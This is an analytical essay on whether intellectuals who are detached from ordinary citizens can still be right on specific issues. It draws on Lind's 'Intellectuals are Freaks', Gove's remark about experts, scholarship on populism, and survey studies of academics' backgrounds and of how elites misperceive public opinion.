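# Can intellectuals be out of touch with ordinary citizens and still be right on specific issues?

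## The populist charge against intellectuals, and the terms it uses

Populists in many countries have accused intellectuals of living apart from most of their fellow citizens and therefore misunderstanding them. The accusation raises a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and of people's reasons for their beliefs. If professors and commentators know little about how most people live, their opinions about society may deserve less trust. But a person can lead a very unusual life and still be right about tariffs or vaccines, so it is unclear how much follows from the accusation even if it is true.

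In *Intellectuals are Freaks*, a short essay published online by The Smart Set in August 2016, the American writer Michael Lind defends the populist charge against intellectuals. By "freaks" he means people who are statistically very unlike the rest of their society, and he counts himself as one. He concedes that populists have often been wrong on particular questions, such as the gold standard, which fixes a currency's value to a weight of gold, and the single tax, a proposal to raise public revenue from a tax on land alone. Yet "by and large they have been right about intellectuals." Intellectuals, he writes, have degrees that most Americans lack, cluster in a few expensive cities and college towns, and move far from home for their careers.

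Lind thinks this distorts intellectuals' judgment when they forget how unusual they are. He exempts the hard sciences. In the social sciences, he says, intellectuals tend to be "both biased and unaware of their own bias." He doesn't defend the dividing line, but his examples suggest a reason for it. People who write about wages, families or nations are writing about a society they belong to, and can easily mistake their own unusual lives for normal ones, a risk chemists don't face when they study molecules.

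One of Lind's examples is a dinner at an Ivy League law school, where he asked the academics at the table whether they considered themselves American patriots. All the Americans said no and called themselves citizens of the world. Lind attributes this to their work, because scholarship and successful scholars both cross borders. One dinner is thin evidence about a whole profession, and the story doesn't show that the professors were mistaken. To show that, Lind argues separately that free movement of people, without a world government to raise taxes, would overburden national welfare states or hand power to right-wing populists. The professors' careers could explain why they overlooked this objection, but they don't show whether it is correct.

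He sees no plot in any of this and mocks the "paranoid populists" who would. His remedy is also mild. He suggests that professors, opinion journalists and foundation experts might spend a year or two working in a shopping mall, hotel, hospital or warehouse before they could advance.

### Three claims

Lind's position contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The *detachment claim* is that intellectuals differ from most citizens in background, experience or values, and know little about how they live. A Washington columnist with a graduate degree who has never worked in a warehouse, and knows nobody who does, is an example. The *correctness claim* is that the view most intellectuals hold on a particular question is true. For example, someone might claim that the professors who defended the gold standard in the 1890s had a better answer on money than the farmers who wanted silver. The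 *unreliability claim* is that intellectuals' detachment makes their conclusions less likely to be true. This would be the case if, for example, policy experts kept wrongly prescribing more schooling for low wages because schooling had worked for them.

Lind asserts the detachment claim outright, and the unreliability claim for social questions only. On correctness he concedes less than he seems to. If the populists had the wrong answer about gold, it doesn't follow that the intellectuals had the right one, unless the question allowed only two answers, and a country choosing a monetary system has more than two. (Economists still argue over how wrong the silver campaigners were.)

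The three claims also need different evidence. A survey of where intellectuals grew up and whom they know could support the detachment claim. The correctness claim depends on the facts about the question at issue, whoever holds the view. The unreliability claim is about how often a group reaches true answers to a certain kind of question, so it requires a count of right and wrong answers and some reason to attribute the wrong ones to detachment.

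### Intellectuals and experts

Lind defines intellectuals by occupation, as academics, opinion journalists and think tank experts. More generally, an intellectual is someone whose work is producing or spreading ideas. The historian Merle Curti, in a text on the American Historical Association's website, used the word for much the same groups but described scholars as "dedicated to the pursuit of truth." The occupational definition is more useful here because it leaves open how well intellectuals pursue the truth, which populists and their critics dispute.

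Many intellectuals are not experts. A columnist who covers a new subject every week may have no expertise in any of them, while an orthodontist has plenty and nobody would call her an intellectual. The word "expert" is also ambiguous. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) takes up a question that Socrates raises in Plato, whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a person pretending to be one. Goldman defines an objective expert as someone who has more true beliefs or fewer false ones in a field than the vast majority of people, knows a substantial body of truths about it, and has the skill to find true answers to new questions. The second condition excludes people who are only slightly better informed than a badly misinformed public. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, "whether or not he really is one."

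Goldman admits that some people use "expert" more loosely, for anyone who thoroughly knows the evidence and rival opinions in a field. Someone like that could be wrong about most of the field's main questions, and would then be a scholar of the subject but not an expert in Goldman's strong sense.

Much of the quarrel over populism and expertise depends on which sense of "expert" is meant. The claim that experts know better than most people is close to true by definition in the objective sense, but in the reputational sense it is a factual claim that may be false. The best-known case is a remark by Michael Gove, then Britain's justice secretary and a leading campaigner for leaving the European Union. People remember him saying, three weeks before the referendum of June 2016, that the country had "had enough of experts."

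The transcript of the interview, Sky News' *EU: In or Out?* (2016), gives the rest of the exchange. The interviewer, Faisal Islam, had listed bodies that opposed leaving, including the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund. Gove replied that people had had enough of experts from organisations with acronyms. Islam interrupted, and Gove then finished the sentence: "saying that they know what is best and getting it consistently wrong." As examples, he had said earlier that these organisations failed to predict the crash of 2008 and that many of them had wanted Britain to join the euro. He added that many took money from the EU and were not truly independent.

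Gove's remark makes sense when read in full. In *Populism, Expertise, and Intellectual Autonomy*, the philosopher Allan Hazlett points out that it would be incoherent if experts were reliable by definition, but that Gove was using the word in something like Goldman's reputational sense, for people with credentials or official standing. For Hazlett, whether Gove was right depends on whether the organisations he criticised are less reliable than ordinary Britons. Gove's examples don't settle this, because failing to foresee the 2008 financial crisis counts against a forecaster, but few voters foresaw it either.

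Gove was at least offering the right kind of evidence, since Goldman lists track records and signs of interest or bias among the things a layperson can use to choose between rival experts. Goldman also lists the number of other experts who agree, which Islam relied on when he said that 600 economists favoured staying and challenged Gove to name eleven who favoured leaving. Gove's complaint differs from Lind's. Gove did call the organisations "distant," but he based his case on their past errors and their funding, and an institution can have a bad record without being out of touch.

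In later interviews Gove has both narrowed and widened the remark. He told Farrar (2017), in *Michael Gove on the Trouble With Experts*, that people should always look for the dissenting voice and test its arguments, though he allowed that some questions, such as whether the earth is round, are settled. Ten years after the original interview he defended even the truncated version to Jack, in *Did Michael Gove's 'enough of experts' rebuke change UK academia?*, saying that expertise in one field doesn't carry over to another and that experts often predict less well than crowds even in their own field. The historian Tanja Bueltmann called the remark a "blanket accusation," an objection that has more force against this wider version than against the sentence Gove was trying to finish in 2016. The political scientist Anand Menon told Jack that people should take experts "with a pinch of salt"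 but that it was ridiculous to tell people not to listen to them at all.

### What makes a politics populist

In *The Populist Zeitgeist*, the political scientist Cas Mudde (2004) gave a definition of populism that many scholars now use. He calls it an ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite," and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Its two opposites are elitism, which accepts the same division but treats the elite as the virtuous side, and pluralism, which rejects the division because it sees society as many groups with different and often conflicting wishes.

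Mudde stresses that the populist's distinction between the people and the elite is moral and doesn't depend on measurable differences in behaviour or attitudes. A populist could therefore find that the elite lives much like everyone else and still call it corrupt. The detachment claim is about such differences, and a sociologist could establish that intellectuals live unlike everyone else without thinking any worse of them.

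The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller (2016), in *What Is Populism?*, sets a stricter test for populism. He argues that criticising elites is necessary for populism, but that almost every politician does it and the criticism is often fair. Populists also claim that they alone represent the people, so anyone who opposes them is not properly part of the people. His example is the Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who asked his domestic critics, "We are the people. Who are you?" By this test, Müller wrote in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *The Trump Era*, Donald Trump is a populist and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders is not, because Sanders never claimed to be the only representative of the real America.

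Julian Müller's *An Epistemic Account of Populism* (2023) reconstructs what populists believe about knowledge. On this account, they hold that common sense lets ordinary people recognise a political truth when they hear it, so they attribute lasting disagreement to the intellectual or moral corruption of the elite. The professors Lind describes, by contrast, are sincere but have generalised from too small a sample.

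Populists in either sense need not reject expertise. Mudde mentions Canada's Social Credit movement, which wanted the people to set the broad aims of policy and experts to work out the means. Hazlett argues that even populists who dismiss an expert consensus mostly defer to politicians, commentators and dissident academics rather than think for themselves.

### A short history of the charge

The word "populist" comes from the People's Party, which American farmers and their allies formed in 1892. The farmers were in debt and felt at the mercy of the banks and the railroads that carried their crops. They wanted public ownership of the railroads and silver money alongside gold, and in their platform they promised to return government to "the plain people." They opposed bankers, monopolists and the two large parties far more than professors. Mudde reports that scholars treat the party as one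 of the defining populist movements, but Jan-Werner Müller concludes that it "was in fact not populist," because its members spoke for the common people and rarely claimed to be the whole people.

The historian Richard Hofstadter made intellectuals central to the discussion with *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life* (1963). According to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Intellectualism*, he was reluctant to define the term but found a common strain of "resentment and suspicion of the life of the mind" and of the people who stand for it. He wrote largely in response to the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists had cast suspicion on thinkers and social critics. According to a summary on NYU's journalism site, he traced the attitude to evangelical revivals, businessmen's admiration for the practical, and the rise of a populist style in politics. He didn't portray the common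 man as an enemy of schooling, since he noted, in a sentence quoted by Inside Higher Ed, that the 19th-century campaign for the common man's rights included free elementary education along with "a dark and sullen suspicion of high culture."

Critics have complained that liberals of Hofstadter's generation projected McCarthyism onto the farmers of the 1890s. Jan-Werner Müller largely agrees, though he also quotes the Georgia Populist Tom Watson railing against "red-eyed Jewish millionaires." Hofstadter attributes suspicion of intellectuals to the resentment of those who feel it, much as Lind attributes the professors' cosmopolitanism to their careers. Neither explanation shows whether the belief in question is true.

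George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama, made this charge in his 1968 presidential campaign and won five southern states. According to Bunk, a website on American history, he ridiculed "over-educated, ivory-tower folks with pointed heads" who couldn't "park a bicycle straight," and told his audiences that such people had long looked down their noses at them. In *Speech at Madison Square Garden*, Wallace (1968) blamed "the theoreticians and the pseudo-intellectuals" for nearly destroying local government and the schools, by which he meant in large part federal action to integrate those schools. But he also argued from track records, as Gove would half a century later. He said the big newspapers thought they knew more than the average citizen, yet had taken Fidel Castro for a Robin Hood. Wallace was right that Castro was a communist, but that did not support his case on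 the schools.

Christopher Lasch, a historian who came out of the American left, made a more scholarly version of the charge. He saw populism as "the authentic voice of democracy," and in *The Revolt of the Elites* (1995) he accused the professional and managerial classes of cutting themselves off from the common life of their country.

The left also has a long history of populist criticism. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin called the people "the only source of moral truth," a line Jan-Werner Müller quotes in *Parsing populism*, an essay for the British think tank IPPR. Mudde finds that from the late 1960s to the early 1980s populist criticism in Western Europe came mainly from the left, including the student militants of 1968 and the early Green parties. He also recounts that when an opponent cited an American legal scholar against the Flemish socialist leader Steve Stevaert, Stevaert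 answered that he would rather rely on "the wisdom of the people."

According to Hazlett, left-wing populists usually attack wealthy business owners, while right-wing populists usually attack established politicians and their intellectual allies. Lind fits neither pattern. He attacks the right's usual target, professors and policy experts, but in defense of trade unions, the welfare state, a higher minimum wage and limits on low-wage immigration.

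## What "out of touch" means, and how far it is true

A person can be out of touch in at least four ways: they may have an upbringing or present circumstances unlike most people's, not know how most people live, hold values that most people don't, or be wrong about what most people think. Lind's essay mixes claims about the first three, and people commonly use the phrase for the fourth too. Each needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true of someone when the others are false.

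Four invented examples show this. Helen is a surgeon's daughter who teaches sociology at an expensive private university. She has spent fifteen years interviewing home care workers, holds the same moral and political views as most people in her country, and reads polls closely. Only her background is unusual. Martin went straight from school to a small-town newspaper, where he writes a column for an average wage. Nearly everyone he knows works at the same unionised plant, so he assumes that most workers in the country have a pension as good as theirs. His values are ordinary and he knows the polls, but he doesn't know how people live elsewhere.

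Ruth cleans hospital wards and writes pamphlets against all armies in the evenings. She lives as millions of others do and knows that almost nobody agrees with her, so only her values set her apart. Paul drives a truck and hosts a weekly programme on local radio. Like most of his listeners, he thinks foreign trade is good for the country, but he believes he is nearly alone in thinking so. He is wrong about public opinion and typical in every other way.

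These conditions probably go together to some extent, since someone who grew up among lawyers and works among professors has few chances to learn how a warehouse runs. But evidence for one doesn't by itself show that the others hold.

### Where academics come from

The best evidence on intellectuals' backgrounds concerns American professors. *Climbing the Ivory Tower* (Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues, 2024) took the faculty lists of nearly all PhD-granting American universities for six years between 1900 and 1969 and looked the professors up in the census. It then traced as many as possible to an earlier census, taken when they were children living with their parents, and noted the father's occupation. The geneticist George Beadle, who won a Nobel Prize in 1958, appears in the 1910 census, for example, as the six-year-old son of a farmer. Because censuses before 1940 did not record income,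 the study estimated each father's income from what men of the same occupation, state, age and race earned in 1940, and ranked him against the fathers of other children born in the same year.

Of the 46,139 academics traced, about half had fathers in the top fifth of the income ranking, and fewer than 5 percent had fathers in the bottom fifth. Children of the top 1 percent made up more than five times their proportional share. These proportions hardly changed over seven decades. The top fifth produced 52.3 percent of academics born before 1870 and 52.6 percent of those born after 1920, although Americans born in 1920 had on average three more years of schooling than those born in 1870.

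Lawyers and doctors came from prosperous homes too. Abramitzky and colleagues found that 50 percent of lawyers and judges and 44 percent of physicians came from the richest fifth of homes, compared with 52 percent of academics. Seven percent of lawyers and 9 percent of doctors came from the poorest fifth, compared with 5 percent of academics. Populists have a point when they complain about professors' origins, but the complaint applies almost as well to lawyers, and many populist politicians are lawyers themselves.

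The differences within academia are larger. At Harvard, Princeton and Yale, at least 60 percent of academics had fathers in the top fifth, compared with 30 to 40 percent at state universities such as Iowa State, Missouri and Nebraska. The share was about 60 percent in the humanities and about 40 percent in mathematics and economics. Law was among the disciplines with the fewest professors from poorer homes. Lind asked his question about patriotism at an Ivy League law school, so if the old pattern has lasted, he was dining in one of the most privileged parts of American academia.

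The pattern also fits badly with Lind's exemption for the hard sciences. Sociology was among the five disciplines with the most professors from poorer homes, and economics was more open than the median discipline. Lind could answer that a chemist's origins don't matter to chemistry. That may be right, but social scientists did not, on average, have more sheltered childhoods than other academics, so their supposed bias can't come from that.

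These figures cover only the roughly 29 percent of listed academics whom the researchers could trace, and the lists stop in 1969. In the sample up to 1956, at least, whether they could trace someone was unrelated to the standing of the department or to the average income of people with the same surname, so the missing academics were probably not very different from those they found. A father's occupation is also only a rough guide to how a family lived, and 23 percent of the academics were farmers' children, which doesn't suggest a closed caste.

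*The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2026) covers the years since then with a different measure, parents' education. It uses a large official survey, which ran from 1993 to 2021, of people with American PhDs in the sciences, engineering, health and social sciences. In 2021, 34 percent of these PhD holders had no parent with a four-year degree, and 13 percent had a parent with a PhD. The 34 percent is a substantial minority, but it is well below the share of Americans whose parents didn't finish college, since even in 2016, by Lind's figure, only about 30 percent of American adults had a four-year degree.

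Stansbury and Rodriguez mainly studied careers after the PhD. They compared people whose parents had no college degree with people who had a parent with a professional or other graduate degree short of a PhD. The people compared had studied the same field at the same university at about the same time, and were of the same race, sex and country of birth. Both groups were equally likely to get permanent academic posts. But among professors with such posts, those from less educated families were 10 percent less likely to be at one of the most research-intensive universities, worked at institutions ranked 11 percent lower, and earned 3 percent less. Differences in published research explained at most two-fifths of the gap in institutional rank, and the researchers found no sign that these professors preferred pay or closeness to family over prestige.

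Stansbury and Rodriguez suspect that contacts and manners matter more. In a summary of their work (2026), they quote from a survey of over 2,000 American academics. One respondent described an academic "dress code and speaking code" that people find hard to learn if they didn't grow up with it, and an ecologist recalled not knowing how to speak "academic-ese." Stansbury and Rodriguez can't test this explanation directly, but they find that professors from less educated families have fewer co-authors and receive fewer citations than their other characteristics would predict.

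These results bear on the populist charge in two ways. If journalists and governments look for experts mainly at famous universities, the professors the public sees and hears are probably more privileged than professors in general, though neither study tracked who appears on television. And if scholars from modest homes succeed by learning to talk and behave like their colleagues, we may not learn much from their origins about how they live now.

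Professors' present circumstances are unusual, whatever their fathers did. Almost every professor has an advanced degree, while Lind says about one in ten American adults has one. Most have moved far from home for work, while he writes that the average American lives about 18 miles from his or her mother. Lind adds that intellectuals are more often single or childless than other people, but admits that he is "aware of no studies" on this and is judging from his own experience, which was largely among writers and think tank staff in Washington. He criticises professors for generalising from an unusual circle of acquaintances and does the same here, though he may be right.

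### What they know about other people's lives

Lind's more serious accusation is that people can pass from well-off suburbs to selective schools to campuses "with only the vaguest idea" of how most of their fellow citizens live. He infers this from where intellectuals live and whom they meet. The example of Helen, the invented sociologist, shows why those facts aren't enough to establish what intellectuals know, and direct evidence is scarce.

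The closest thing to a test concerns politicians. Thal (2023), in *Do Political Elites Have Accurate Perceptions of Social Conditions?*, surveyed 1,265 candidates for American state legislatures and found that they tended to overestimate how many people were in financial difficulty, though they sometimes underestimated it, especially the Republicans. He had suspected that politicians oppose policies that help people on low incomes partly because they don't realise how many of their constituents are struggling. According to *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), a Niskanen Center podcast on this research, correcting the candidates' mistakes did little to change their opinions. Ignorance of living conditions may therefore affect what politicians support less than critics assume.

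Another of Thal's studies, of affluent Americans in general, better supports Lind's suspicion. According to PoliSciData's summary, affluent people had a much rosier view of crime, joblessness, schools and access to health care than the wider public did. Thal attributes this to isolation, since people who rarely meet anyone poorer judge the country by their own neighbourhood. Lind thinks professors do the same when they recommend college for everyone.

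So wealthy citizens erred towards optimism and would-be legislators mostly towards pessimism, possibly because candidates spend months listening to voters' complaints. Professors and columnists could err in either direction, since many of them read about poverty for a living but few live near it. Researchers could find out by asking a sample of academics how many households can't pay an unexpected bill, then comparing their answers with those of other citizens and with the true figure. This would test only their knowledge of rates and averages. A professor could get every number right without knowing what a night shift does to a family, and the year in a warehouse or a hospital that Lind proposes would teach more about that kind of experience than about statistics.

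### Where values differ, and where the gap is small

Verasight's *Most say the gap between the public and elite is bigger* (2023) reports that 67 percent of 2,000 American adults agreed that the political differences between the elite and the people are larger than the differences among the people. Only about 5 percent disagreed. The survey measured opinions about the gap, not its size.

Survey evidence supports Lind on globalisation. In *Why Are Elites More Cosmopolitan than Masses?*, Strijbis, Teney and Helbling compare public polls with their own survey of elites in five countries. In all five, elites leaned towards cosmopolitan positions and the public towards positions that put the national community first. This is much better evidence than Lind's dinner, where the law professors answered in front of one another. It concerns elites in general rather than intellectuals, but it makes the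 professors' answers less surprising.

Henderson's *The Grand Canyon-Sized Chasm Between Elites and Ordinary Americans* reports a difference that looks more dramatic. In it, 55 percent of Ivy League graduates think the United States gives people too much individual freedom, against 16 percent of voters. But most Ivy League graduates are not intellectuals in Lind's sense, and a question about "individual freedom" in general doesn't show whether people had guns, speech or low taxes in mind.

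The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued in a 2022 article that researchers have exaggerated the gaps between political elites and ordinary people. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) describes his analysis and repeats it with changes. Kertzer gathered 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. In these experiments, participants read about a political decision, and researchers randomly change a detail of it to measure how much the change shifts participants' answers. Kertzer compared the two groups' reactions to 162 of these changes. After a correction for the number of tests, the groups differed significantly on only 19 of them, about 12 percent.

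Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 comparisons they thought unsuitable, such as placebo tests, and combined those that were nearly the same. The share with a significant difference rose to 23 percent, so elites and the public still looked alike most of the time. But of the 139 changes they kept, only 28 had a detectable effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If neither group reacts to a change, the two will look alike however differently they think. Among the 30 changes that did affect elites, the public reacted differently in 63 percent of cases. That figure is probably too high, because selecting cases where elites reacted strongly also tends to select those where they differ from the public. The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than Kertzer's 88 percent agreement suggests.

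Kertzer's evidence on opinions is stronger. He used twelve pairs of surveys on foreign policy from 1975 to 2018, covering 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public, and calculated the correlation between the two groups' opinions across issues. A correlation of 1 would mean that support among leaders rose and fell exactly in step with support among the public, and 0 would mean that there was no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.80 in 1986 to 0.38 in 2016, the year Lind wrote his essay. When Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences between the two groups, they rose to between 0.76 and 0.90. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 without any adjustment among the comparison group in the experiments, on topics beyond foreign policy.

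Kertzer shows that leaders and the public mostly rank policies in a similar order. Much of the remaining difference is due to the leaders' demographics, as members of the public with similar backgrounds tend to think as they do. But a high correlation between the two groups' views doesn't mean that they agree. It could be perfect even if leaders were twenty points keener than the public on every foreign commitment.

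In Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), the economist Tyler Cowen concluded from this that elites "are arguing from their class and demographic biases" and not from their expertise, although he added that a bias can be a good thing. The claim about class and demographics fits Kertzer's result and is close to what populists say. The claim that elites aren't arguing from expertise needs more support, because people of the same age and social position may share an opinion out of shared prejudice or because they have had access to the same information, and a demographic adjustment removes both.

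### Misjudging what the public thinks

Researchers have studied this kind of detachment most closely, and it is widespread. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) asked 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, especially Republicans. According to Good Authority, which reported figures from an early version of the study, conservative politicians were off by more than 20 percentage points and liberal ones by several. Going through a campaign and an election did not make their estimates more accurate.

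Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira studied unelected people in politics, including political journalists, opinion writers and think tank staff, along with lobbyists, judges' clerks and civil servants. Several of these groups are intellectuals by Lind's definition. Furnas told the Niskanen Center podcast that, across ten policies, these people overestimated public support by about 12 points for policies they strongly favoured and underestimated it by about the same amount for policies they strongly opposed. Neither occupation nor party made a difference. Elites in both parties overestimated support for a carbon tax and underestimated support for a wealth tax.

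Furnas and LaPira did not find the conservative tilt that Broockman and Skovron had found in politicians. Furnas suggested a reason but has not tested it. Elected officials hear from people who write letters and turn up at meetings. These people tend to be older, whiter and better off than average, and those groups lean conservative. Journalists and researchers don't hear from people this way and may assume that others agree with them, a tendency psychologists call the false consensus effect. Ordinary people have it too. Furnas guessed that elites still judge public opinion better than the public does, but he didn't ask the public.

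*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, with 4,852 foreign policy leaders (among them academics, journalists and think tank staff) and 13,687 members of the public. The leaders estimated what share of Americans held each of 24 views, and came close on only one. The correlation between their estimates and the actual shares was 0.06, which is almost no relation. Studies of domestic issues have found correlations between 0.58 and 0.82.

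When leaders misjudged public opinion, they nearly always thought the public more isolationist than it was. In 2018 and 2020, at least 94 percent of them underestimated how many Americans thought international trade was good for the economy, and in later surveys large majorities overestimated how many wanted less immigration. Leaders who favoured an active foreign policy and leaders who opposed it both made this mistake, so it didn't come from assuming that the public agreed with them. They seem to have relied on a stereotype of Americans as inward-looking.

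In 2018 Kertzer and colleagues added an experiment to check whether such questions are simply hard for everyone. They asked 588 leaders and 1,000 other adults about an imaginary war in which the United States could send troops to drive out an invader. Half the participants read that NATO supported sending troops, and the other half read that NATO opposed it. NATO's approval raised public support by 19 points, but leaders expected a rise of only 4. When NATO approved, leaders underestimated public support by 43 points, while the public underestimated it by 28. Academics and think tank staff did about as badly as people from Congress or the executive branch, and the most educated leaders made the largest errors. Kertzer and colleagues note that another team found elites judged public opinion on domestic questions better than the public did, so this failure may be limited to foreign affairs.

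The foreign policy experts in this experiment thought ordinary Americans disagreed with them more than they really did. Populists could fairly cite this as proof that the experts don't understand their own country, but it is the same kind of mistake that Paul, the truck driver, makes when he thinks he is alone in favouring trade. The surveys of Strijbis and colleagues give some support to Lind's contrast between cosmopolitan professors and a more patriotic public, but a reader who takes that contrast as a picture of the typical voter could easily make the same mistake as the experts.

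Legislators' unusual backgrounds may contribute to these errors. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, notes that legislators come disproportionately from affluent families and that the people they know can shape their picture of voters. He also allows that officials may err for a reason unrelated to class, by projecting their own preferences onto others.

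### Corruption is a separate charge

None of this evidence shows that intellectuals are dishonest or self-serving. A professor can know little about ordinary people's lives and still be honest, just as a mayor who grew up in her town can take bribes. Populists often combine the charges of being out of touch and being corrupt, because they see the elite's fault as moral. To support a charge of corruption, they would need to show that someone had an interest in reaching a certain conclusion and that this interest influenced what the person said. Gove made such a charge in his remark about EU funding, but he showed only the interest, not its effect.

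The same opinion can be called out of touch or self-interested. Lind thinks intellectuals recommend more education because they did well at school themselves. A harsher critic could say that universities recommend studying because they earn money from students. Lind's description counts somewhat against this reading, since he says pundits and policy experts give the same advice as professors, and most of them gain nothing when enrolment rises.

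Scholars of domestic politics often blame corporate lobbying for legislators' mistakes about public opinion, because legislators who hear constantly from business may take its demands for the public's. Kertzer and colleagues argue that lobbying can't explain the errors of foreign policy leaders. Corporate lobbies generally want more trade and more immigration, so leaders under their influence should have overestimated public support for both, but they underestimated it.

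Elites and ordinary citizens can also both act out of self-interest. Bram, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments that gave local politicians, state legislators and members of the public chances to entrench their own party in power. All the groups were similarly willing to do so, and the most willing included committed ideologues and politicians in closely fought districts. The experiments didn't test bribery, and they studied politicians rather than professors. But the results count against dividing society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, because the voters treated their opponents about as badly as the politicians did.

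## Whether the two claims contradict each other

Whether detached intellectuals can be right on an issue depends partly on what being right means. An economist who opposes a tariff on imported steel might say that it has raised the price of steel, that it will eliminate more jobs than it saves, and that the government should repeal it. The statement about prices is a factual claim that invoices could largely settle. The statement about jobs is a forecast. Checking it would require picking a period and comparing employment with what it would have been without the tariff, which nobody can observe directly. The call for repeal is a judgment about what to do, and it depends on how much a steelworker's job matters compared with cheaper cars.

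People can accept some of these parts and reject others. An admiral might agree with the economist about prices and jobs but want to keep the tariff so that the country can build warships in a war. A lawyer might think the tariff will save jobs on balance but want it repealed because it breaks a treaty. So when someone says economists are right about tariffs, it may be unclear which part they mean.

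Some philosophers doubt that a verdict can be true or false, but populists and their opponents seldom do. In *Epistocracy and populism*, Kiik argues that populists share an assumption with epistocrats, who want to give the better informed more political power. Both assume that political questions have correct answers, though they disagree about who can see them. Julian Müller adds that populists could hardly think otherwise, because if the people and the elite each had their own truth, calling the elite corrupt would make no sense.

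A reader who doubts that value judgments can be shown to be right can still ask whether a policy serves a stated goal. In an example of Müller's, people who all care about the working poor disagree about minimum wage laws because they trust different studies. Evidence can show which of them is right about whether the laws help, even if nothing could show that they ought to care about the poor.

Detachment probably affects an intellectual's recommendations more than her factual claims. Surveys find that elites lean towards cosmopolitan views, and people with these views may give less weight to jobs in their own country than most voters do. This could change the economist's recommendation, but it is hard to see how it would change her reading of steel prices. She might be right about prices and still recommend something that most citizens reject because their priorities differ from hers.

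### People and propositions

The two claims are consistent because both can be true in the same situation. An economist who has never met a steelworker can read the price records correctly and report that a tariff raised steel prices. She is then right about the tariff despite her detachment. Her detachment is a fact about her, but whether her report is correct depends on what the tariff did to prices, and that would be the same if every economist took a job in a mill. She would be equally detached if she had misread the records and been wrong, so detachment neither guarantees correctness nor rules it out.

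The two claims can contradict each other when the issue is about ordinary people. The surveys of foreign policy leaders showed that experts can badly misjudge what share of Americans support trade. A critic who calls them out of touch because they get this figure wrong is denying that they are right about it. But the claims contradict each other only when they are about the same fact. Someone who knows little about how most people live can still know that most of them have no degree.

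Unreliable people can also be right by luck. A columnist who opposes everything the president proposes will be right to oppose a harmful tariff, but he would have opposed a useful one too. His being right about the tariff is therefore a poor reason to trust him on the next proposal.

Being right doesn't show that someone is in touch, either. The economist could learn what happened to steel prices without leaving her office, and might have no idea what a layoff does to a family. Defenders of experts sometimes answer the charge that experts are out of touch by listing things they got right. That is a good reply to someone who says that experts are usually wrong, but Lind could accept every item on the list and still say that they are out of touch.

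### Four versions of the charge

The mildest version of the populist charge is only that intellectuals are out of touch, and many people who accept this may accept little of the rest. Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) collect survey results on such views in *Who supports science-related populism?* In Belgium, 42 percent of respondents agreed that people with many diplomas don't really know what makes the world go round. In Italy, 14 percent agreed that people with advanced degrees don't understand the problems of ordinary people. Someone could hold either opinion and still follow a doctor's advice.

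The unreliability claim goes further, but it is compatible with the correctness claim, because a group that is wrong too often can still be right on specific issues. Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Science Barometer 2025* (2025), a survey of 2,011 people in Germany, found that about a quarter agreed that people should rely more on common sense and less on scientific studies, while about 40 percent disagreed. People can agree with that statement without thinking that any particular study is mistaken, because it only calls for relying less on studies. In the same survey, 55 percent called science the best way to get reliable information about the world.

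A much stronger version holds that intellectuals are wrong whenever they contradict common sense. Trump (2016) came close to this in *Let Me Ask America a Question*, an op-ed from his campaign for the Republican nomination. He wrote that on every major issue "the people are right and the governing elite are wrong," and listed taxes, the size of government, trade, immigration and foreign policy. He was mainly attacking politicians, though he included pundits in the same "club." His immediate complaint was that Colorado's Republicans had chosen convention delegates without a popular vote, so he may have cared more about who should decide than about who knew best.

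Müller calls the populist faith in common sense "epistemic optimism" and quotes Trump's sentence as an example. He also cites the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, who explained why he refused to take part in election debates by comparing the economy to a road blocked by a fallen tree. Orbán said that some people stand around with theories about how to move the tree, while others see that they should start pulling. According to Müller, epistemic optimists needn't believe that ordinary people could devise good policies, only that they can judge the policies experts offer. He thinks this explains why populist movements often have experts of their own.

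This version implies that intellectuals cannot be right on a disputed issue, meaning one on which most of them disagree with most ordinary citizens. A single disputed issue on which intellectuals were right would refute it. It also does not easily explain a divided public. If 55 percent of citizens favour a tariff and 45 percent oppose it, common sense has led people to two different answers, and the populist has to explain why almost half of them went wrong.

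Müller thinks that populists explain such disagreement by corruption. This leads to the harshest version of the charge, that intellectuals are a corrupt body whose opinions should be disregarded. He distinguishes two kinds of corruption. Morally corrupt people know the truth but argue against it for their own ends, while epistemically corrupt people can't recognize it even when someone shows it to them. He suggests that populists might blame the second kind on lives cut off from everyday experience. In that case, the detachment claim would be a premise in the argument for corruption.

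Taken literally, the claim that someone's word counts for nothing doesn't mean that what they say is false. Roger White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), describes using other people's beliefs like thermometer readings, as more or less reliable signs of the facts. A broken thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right when it is 20 degrees, but its reading is no reason to believe that it is. If intellectuals were like this, the correctness claim could be true of them by accident, and we would need other evidence to find out. Populists who explain all lasting disagreement by corruption go further. They treat intellectuals' disagreement with the people as a sign that the intellectuals are lying or blind, so they can't allow that the intellectuals are right on that issue.

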